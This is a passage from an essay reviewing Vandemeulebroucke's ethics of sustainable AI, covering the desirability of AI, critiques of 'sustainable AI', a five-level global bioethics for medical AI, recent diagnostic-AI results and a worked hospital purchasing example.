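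The choice of what to sustain therefore changes which harms look urgent. Owe and Baum write that many kinds of water and air pollution disperse quickly and hardly affect future generations' ability to sustain themselves, and that social justice among people alive today often has little effect on it either, though they allow that these things may matter for other reasons. For Vandemeulebroucke, pollution and injustice around mines and waste sites are central to sustainability. An ethics of desirability could adopt either view, and its conclusions about which AI to build could be very different depending on the choice.

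### Need, wish and who decides

In 2023 Vandemeulebroucke put the question of desirability more simply when he asked societies to separate what they need AI for from what they only wish to do with it. His slides for the Goethe-Institut list this task under the sustainability of AI, next to preventing AI technology from becoming obsolete. In the talk, he also asked whether technologies could become "more earthly", meaning better adjusted to natural processes. Like Feenberg's house, this suggests changing how technology develops as well as limiting the damage.

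Taken literally, "need" is too strict a test. Owe and Baum point out that human beings need food, clothing and shelter, but don't strictly need AI to steer vehicles or search the internet. By that standard, nearly every AI system counts as a wish rather than a need. It is more useful to judge need in relation to a goal. For example, a region that has decided to protect its forests needs AI to do so only if wardens, satellites and ordinary statistics can't do the job well enough.

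Rehak proposes that people should not use AI where conventional methods give similarly usable results. He also warns against "unformation", his word for data that people keep collecting when they already know enough to act. An AI system that made another map of a dying forest would produce unformation if the government already knew what to do and was using the research as an excuse to wait.

Such rules help to answer the complaint that developers can act on criteria but not on desirability. Bolte and colleagues concede that criteria for single systems have the advantage of showing who can change what. But desirability is a question for an earlier stage, and often for people other than the developers. A ministry could ask what it wants to achieve, whether a simpler method would work and who would bear the costs. If it still wanted the AI system, it could then give the developers a checklist.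 Bolte and colleagues grant that checklists have merits in specific contexts, which leaves room for this combination, but they don't work out such a procedure.

They also don't say who should make the decision. They want to hear from people with little say in AI policy, including those who live near mines and waste sites, and even from natural environments. They don't explain who would represent a river, or what should happen if a mining town wants the jobs. Rehak calls for collective negotiation, preferably without anyone who has a stake in AI. He points out that software can optimise a city's traffic only after people have decided whether to favour cars, bicycles, clean air or short journeys.

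The best reply is that companies and their investors already choose most of the AI that people build, so the fair comparison is between their choices and an imperfect public procedure. Elected councils decide whether to allow a new road without first agreeing on a theory of the good life, and they could do the same for a data centre. This works less well across borders, since a recycler in Ghana has no vote in Germany. Excluding AI companies from these decisions completely would remove the people who know most about how much water and energy their systems use.

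### Schütze's case against sustainable AI

Schütze (2024), in *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, also starts from Feenberg but reaches a harsher conclusion. Schütze looks at AI as a tool, as a network of people, materials and companies, and as an ideology that makes technology seem the natural answer to social problems. Van Wynsberghe's work on the sustainability of AI belongs to the network view. Schütze thinks this work does not go far enough, because people who ask for cleaner AI still assume that the future must contain AI. Schütze argues that their hopes make the present economy look able to repair itself, and so help preserve the exploitation of workers, users and nature on which the AI industry depends.

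Schütze's main illustration comes from the writer Elizabeth Kolbert. Engineers changed the flow of the Chicago River to serve industry, which opened a route to the Great Lakes for Asian carp, an invasive fish. They then electrified part of the river to keep the carp out. Schütze likens using AI to repair environmental damage to electrifying the river, because both add more control to a problem that control created.

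But Schütze reports that the electric barrier has so far kept the carp out of Lake Michigan. Someone who regrets the changes to the river still has to decide what to do about the fish, and the barrier may be part of the best available answer. Schütze concedes that AI may help to manage water, energy and traffic, though with considerable drawbacks. Feenberg's theory is compatible with such uses. Schütze quotes him as saying that existing technology reproduces the capitalist order. But if technologies can develop along different paths, a different kind of AI might not reproduce it.

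Schütze responds to van Wynsberghe's 2021 article but doesn't cite the 2022 one, which is much closer to Schütze's own position. Near the end, Schütze asks why people plan these systems in the first place, who benefits, and whether social or political answers would be better. An ethics of desirability raises the same questions. The remaining dispute is about the phrase "sustainable AI", which Schütze thinks serves the industry. Bolte and colleagues want to keep sustainability as a guide for AI, although by their own definition the phrase poorly describes any single system.

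### The third wave

In a 2024 paper that Vandemeulebroucke did not co-author, Bolte and van Wynsberghe used the definition of sustainability from the 2022 article to place their field in a history of AI ethics. They describe a first wave of writing about future superintelligent machines and a second wave about faults in existing systems, such as biased data. Second-wave ethicists hope that better design will change society. Third-wave ethicists examine the structures around a system, and often who gains when ethicists ignore them. They hope that social change will lead to better design. Bolte and van Wynsberghe count sustainable AI as only part of the third wave, because scholars of racial bias such as Ruha Benjamin have also examined these structures.

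They regard the first wave, which includes work on human extinction, as speculative and concerned with technology that does not exist, though they note that it continues alongside the other two. By late 2026 this description was out of date, because testers and companies were assessing the danger in actual models. The independent evaluation group METR, for example, tests models from several companies for abilities that could make them dangerous. Any estimate of the chance of extinction is still a matter of judgement. Research on extinction risk also does not have to compete with concern for the environment, since Owe and Baum include both under sustainability.

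The question of desirability has spread slowly. *The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 92 papers on AI's environmental impact, found through a database search in March 2024. Only three mentioned not developing or not using an AI system as a possible solution. One was the 2022 article, and van Wynsberghe had co-written another. Of the 150 solutions counted across the papers, 65 were technical, mostly more efficient software. Responsibility was assigned to developers in 73 papers. Five papers were classed as pessimistic about whether AI can become sustainable enough. The 2022 article was not one of them, which fits its authors' belief that AI could develop in a better way.

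The search was done less than two years after the article appeared and used a single database that may underrepresent philosophy, so it shows only the early response. Kudina and colleagues share the concern, raised in the article, that technical fixes push aside the question of whether an AI application is necessary. They also find that most of the philosophical papers, including this article, give only general directions. They want ethicists to work with developers on the conflicts that arise in particular applications.

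## Who bears the costs: a global ethics for AI in healthcare

In a 2024 article, Vandemeulebroucke applied the idea of AI as a world object to healthcare, the application he knows best. He published it in *Pflügers Archiv*, a physiology journal, so he was writing for medical scientists as well as ethicists. He argued that a hospital should consider more than whether an AI system is safe and fair for its own patients, because making and discarding the system can damage the health of people elsewhere.

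### Principlism

Most writing on the ethics of medical AI relies in some form on *principlism*, an approach that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made popular. Its four principles are that doctors should respect patients' own decisions (autonomy), do them good (beneficence), avoid harming them (non-maleficence) and treat people fairly (justice). Writers on AI often add others, such as transparency. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, for example, draws 18 narrower principles from 15 papers and sorts its interview findings under the original four.

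Vandemeulebroucke grants that principlism gives doctors a practical way to deal with hard cases such as euthanasia, but he objects that it concentrates on the doctor and the individual patient. He follows the bioethicist Henk ten Have, who thinks this focus has made illness look like a private condition and responsibility. Applied to AI, principlism leads ethicists to examine a single care relationship, hospital or society, and to miss the people and environments that supply the technology. He also counts it as an ethics of carefulness, because it takes the technology for granted.

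This is a fair description of how people use the four principles, but the principles themselves are not local. Non-maleficence forbids harm, and a miner with damaged lungs has been harmed. *Environmentally sustainable development and use of artificial intelligence in health care* (Richie, 2022) uses the principles of biomedical ethics as one of its sources for judging AI's environmental impact. The last of the World Health Organization's six principles for medical AI also covers sustainability. So a principlist could accept most of Vandemeulebroucke's conclusions without changing theories.

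### Five levels

His alternative comes from *global bioethics*. The biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter complained in 1988 that bioethicists had become absorbed in medical options and forgotten that their field was meant to combine human values with ecological facts. Ten Have later gave global bioethics the task of improving the worldwide conditions and social structures on which health depends. Vandemeulebroucke had already sketched a global approach to medical AI in 2022 with Yvonne Denier and Chris Gastmans. The 2024 version has five levels:

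| Level | Whom it concerns | An issue he places there |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-relational | Patients, staff and the care between them | Systems need a constant supply of patients' data, which threatens privacy |
| Organisational | A hospital or nursing home | Staff may trust a system's advice too much (*automation bias*) |
| Societal | A country or region | Training data often leave out women, minorities and rural people |
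| Global | People and environments worldwide | Mining and e-waste harm communities that gain little from AI |
| Historical | People not yet born | Today's choices shape the healthcare and the world they inherit |

The levels overlap. Hospitals may compete for the best AI system, which is an organisational issue, but countries may also compete for it, which makes it a global issue too.

Vandemeulebroucke thought that most ethical analyses stopped at the third level. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of this, because it checked 673 publications on hospital AI against the WHO's six principles. Of these, 49% discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth and 42% discussed autonomy in depth, but only 6% discussed "responsiveness and sustainability" in depth. Of 60 publications on generative AI, one discussed that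 last principle in depth. None of the 44 that developed a particular medical system did.

These results support him, and the 6% may even overstate attention to the environment, since the WHO's sixth principle also covers other topics. The search ended in December 2023, so it can't show whether his article changed anything. Ihaddouchen and colleagues also found that publications discussed an average of two principles in depth both before and after the WHO issued its guidance in 2021. A better list of topics may therefore do little to change what researchers examine.

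### Whose health counts?

Vandemeulebroucke's central argument starts from the claim that AI's material impacts make people ill, mostly in the communities least likely to benefit from AI. He concludes that anyone discussing medical AI must ask whose health they are considering, and that AI is itself a potential new global health issue.

The first premise rests on the damage from mines and waste sites, and he adds a possible rise in insect-borne disease. Nobody knows how much of the damage from mines and waste sites is due to AI, and medical AI is only part of all AI. The premise therefore gives a hospital reason to investigate its suppliers, but the hospital can't work out from it how many people its purchase will hurt.

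The second premise is also mostly right. Vandemeulebroucke cites the WHO's finding that healthcare produces nearly 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions while thousands of health centres in poorer countries have no electricity. A clinic without power can't run AI, but the people it serves still live with the changing climate. He adds that such communities exist in rich countries too.

The pattern has exceptions. People in Taiwan live with the water use of chip factories but also have modern hospitals. Richie notes that AI could also bring medical services to underserved areas. A system that reads scans may do the most good where there is no radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images). Where that is possible, supplying clinics in these areas with electricity and software would reduce the injustice more than keeping AI out of richer hospitals.

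Doctors have special duties to the people in their care, so a hospital can reasonably reject a demand that it help everyone equally. Those duties are a less convincing answer to a complaint about harm, since a duty to one patient doesn't permit a doctor to poison somebody else. The hospital contributes only slightly and indirectly to any one miner's illness, but it still has a duty to avoid harm that it could prevent with little sacrifice.

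The same reasoning applies to X-ray machines and disposable gloves. Vandemeulebroucke accepts this and raises the question of sustainability for all medical practices, so "global health issue" may describe healthcare's whole supply chain better than it describes AI in particular. He calls AI only a *potential* global health issue, which is as much as the evidence supports.

### People not yet born

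On the historical level, Vandemeulebroucke appeals to intergenerational justice, the idea that people alive today owe something to those who come later. He admits it is hard to determine what they owe, and recommends precaution. He also thinks the question is urgent because hospitals can still change how they adopt AI. He quotes a warning by Scott Robbins and van Wynsberghe against "blindly going forward" into dependence on a technology with a very high environmental impact.

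The point about dependence is stronger than the general appeal to precaution. Future people will inherit polluted ground and a warmer climate, but also any medical knowledge that AI helps to produce, so caution about the environment may put their health at risk. Dependence is different because it removes their choice. If hospitals stop training radiologists, the next generation can't easily give up the software, whatever it learns about the harms.

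Despite its name, this level looks mostly forward. In a footnote, Vandemeulebroucke says that a study of the past should complement it.

### What medical AI can now do

Any judgement about who benefits depends on how well the systems work. In 2024 Vandemeulebroucke wrote that robust validation and clinical uptake of these systems were "difficult and currently lacking". The evidence on diagnostic systems has improved a great deal since then.

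Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of general physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

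DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) explains that a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely illnesses, another chooses up to three tests per round, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and teeth that were falling out. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders. The panel identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

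The physicians were generalists who worked alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and that none took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also doesn't establish whether patients fare better. A written case contains findings already recorded, whereas real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to harmful treatment. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

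Even so, Vandemeulebroucke's sentence about validation is now too pessimistic as a general description. Better systems make it harder to justify withholding AI from patients on environmental grounds, and they increase what communities lose if they bear the burdens of AI but can't get the care.

A system like MAI-DxO could be good or bad for the environment overall. Running five roles probably takes more computing than generating a single answer, but the cost-watching role can veto expensive tests that add little, and each test avoided saves materials and energy.

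### A hospital considers a scan reader

Suppose a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year is deciding whether to buy an AI system that helps radiologists read them. All the numbers about this hospital and its systems are invented.

On the individual-relational level, the hospital would ask whether the supplier may reuse patients' scans, and whether radiologists would still make real decisions. On the organisational level, it would worry about radiologists accepting the system's mistakes or ignoring its correct warnings. It could have radiologists record their own reading before seeing the system's. On the societal level, it would check accuracy separately for women, older people and ethnic minorities, and ask how much power the supplier would gain over prices.

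The hospital knows least about the global level. Ihaddouchen and colleagues cite two carbon figures, but neither fits the hospital's case. The first, 284,000 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, was calculated by Strubell and colleagues for a non-medical language-processing model and includes an automated search through many possible designs. The second is a claim that AI can cut healthcare's emissions by about 80%. This can't be right for healthcare as a whole, since better diagnosis doesn't eliminate the emissions from heating hospitals or manufacturing drugs. The cited source is about AI that diagnoses without a doctor, so the figure more plausibly describes particular examinations.

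A scan reader using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would emit between 0.2 and 8.2 tonnes of CO2, depending on whether its electricity came from the cleanest or dirtiest supply that Falk and van Wynsberghe cite. The hospital can estimate these emissions, but it would struggle to learn who mined the metals in the servers. It could still require the supplier to take back old equipment and prove that licensed recyclers handled it.

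On the historical level, the hospital would ask whether it still planned to train enough radiologists to check or replace the system in 20 years.

These questions are all useful, but they may not lead to a decision. A hospital might have to choose between a system that finds 30 extra early tumours a year but needs new servers every three years, and one that finds 27 and runs on computers the hospital already owns. Under Vandemeulebroucke's five levels, the hospital should weigh three more early diagnoses a year against the harm done by making and scrapping the servers, but the scheme includes no method for doing so. Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe found the same fault in checklists.

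Vandemeulebroucke sharpens the conflict by agreeing with the ethicists Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley that failing to use the best system harms patients, so every institution will have a duty to adopt it. He mentions this duty because it could start an endless race between hospitals. But if the duty is real, the hospital must buy the system that finds 30 tumours, whatever its global effects. If those effects can override the duty, he needs to explain when.

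The scheme can still settle some cases. If both systems found 30 tumours, the hospital should take the one that needs no new servers. The hospital can also set conditions on recycling, electricity and training without giving up any benefit to patients. Only the remaining conflicts need a rule for weighing benefits against harms. Here, the more accurate system seems the better choice, because three early cancers are at stake and there is no evidence that a few servers would do comparable harm.

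### Rules for choosing

Richie thinks the most significant ethical consideration about AI in healthcare should be its environmental impact, ahead of faults in the software. This is hard to accept as a rule for one hospital, because a scan reader that misses tumours is a bad purchase however little energy it uses. It is more plausible as a priority for researchers, who have studied faulty software far more than pollution. Richie also argues that counting carbon is not enough, and Vandemeulebroucke cites her on this point.

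*Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller set of rules. It uses three concepts that the philosopher David Schlosberg drew from American citizens' movements for environmental justice. *Distributive justice* concerns who gets the benefits and burdens, *procedural justice* concerns who decides, and *justice as recognition* concerns whether institutions treat some people, or some species, as worth less than others.

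For distribution, they propose that developing an AI system is just if it meets three conditions together:

- Its benefits outweigh its environmental impact.
- It maximises the benefits for those who are worst off.
- It promotes, or at least doesn't violate, a minimum level of well-being.

The scan reader might well meet the first condition. It would probably fail the second, because almost nothing a hospital in a rich country buys does the most possible for the world's poorest people. A developer could come closer by supplying the system cheaply to clinics without radiologists, but "maximises" still sets a very demanding standard. The third condition is more useful because it would direct attention to a supplier whose miners lack clean water, even if the system saved many lives elsewhere.

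Van Uffelen and colleagues' procedural conditions would give everyone affected a voice and give significant weight to the groups affected most. They accept that not everyone can participate directly, and that animals and future generations could take part only through representatives or in imagination. For recognition, they ask whether the decision treats everyone affected as full partners in social life and supports their self-respect. A hospital that never asked about miners would fail this recognition test even if its servers harmed nobody.

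They concede that their criteria are vague and that nobody has a common measure for environmental damage and AI's benefits. They want the criteria to prompt public debate rather than serve as a checklist. That is a reasonable aim for a first proposal, but it leaves a purchasing committee with much the same problem as the five levels do. They do improve on Vandemeulebroucke by stating conditions a system could fail.

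### The workers behind the system

In *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI*, Waelen and van Wynsberghe (2025) say that research on sustainable AI, including van Wynsberghe's own, has focused too much on the environment. They argue that the ecological, social and economic pillars of sustainability depend on one another. For example, a mine that pollutes a river can make local people ill and ruin their farms, so they lose income too.

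Waelen and van Wynsberghe pay particular attention to *data workers*, who label images or rate chatbots' answers. Many work for outsourcing firms on short contracts, and others are paid by the task through online platforms, with no job security and little legal protection. Waelen and van Wynsberghe acknowledge that this work gives opportunities to people excluded from the ordinary labour market, but deny that this excuses exploitation.

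Vandemeulebroucke's article discusses labour in mines and at waste sites but leaves out data workers. In the hospital example, they belong on the global level, which would then include the question of who labelled the training scans and on what terms. That question may be easier to answer than where the copper came from, because the developer commissioned the labelling or bought the labelled data.

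Neither van Uffelen and colleagues nor Ihaddouchen and colleagues cite Vandemeulebroucke. Waelen and van Wynsberghe don't cite him either, although they work at the Bonn lab. Vandemeulebroucke does cite Richie's article, which came out two years before his. The subject has reached medical readers, for instance through *The urgency of environmentally sustainable and socially just deployment of artificial intelligence* (Osmanlliu, Senkaiahliyan and colleagues, 2025) in *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal on the delivery of care.
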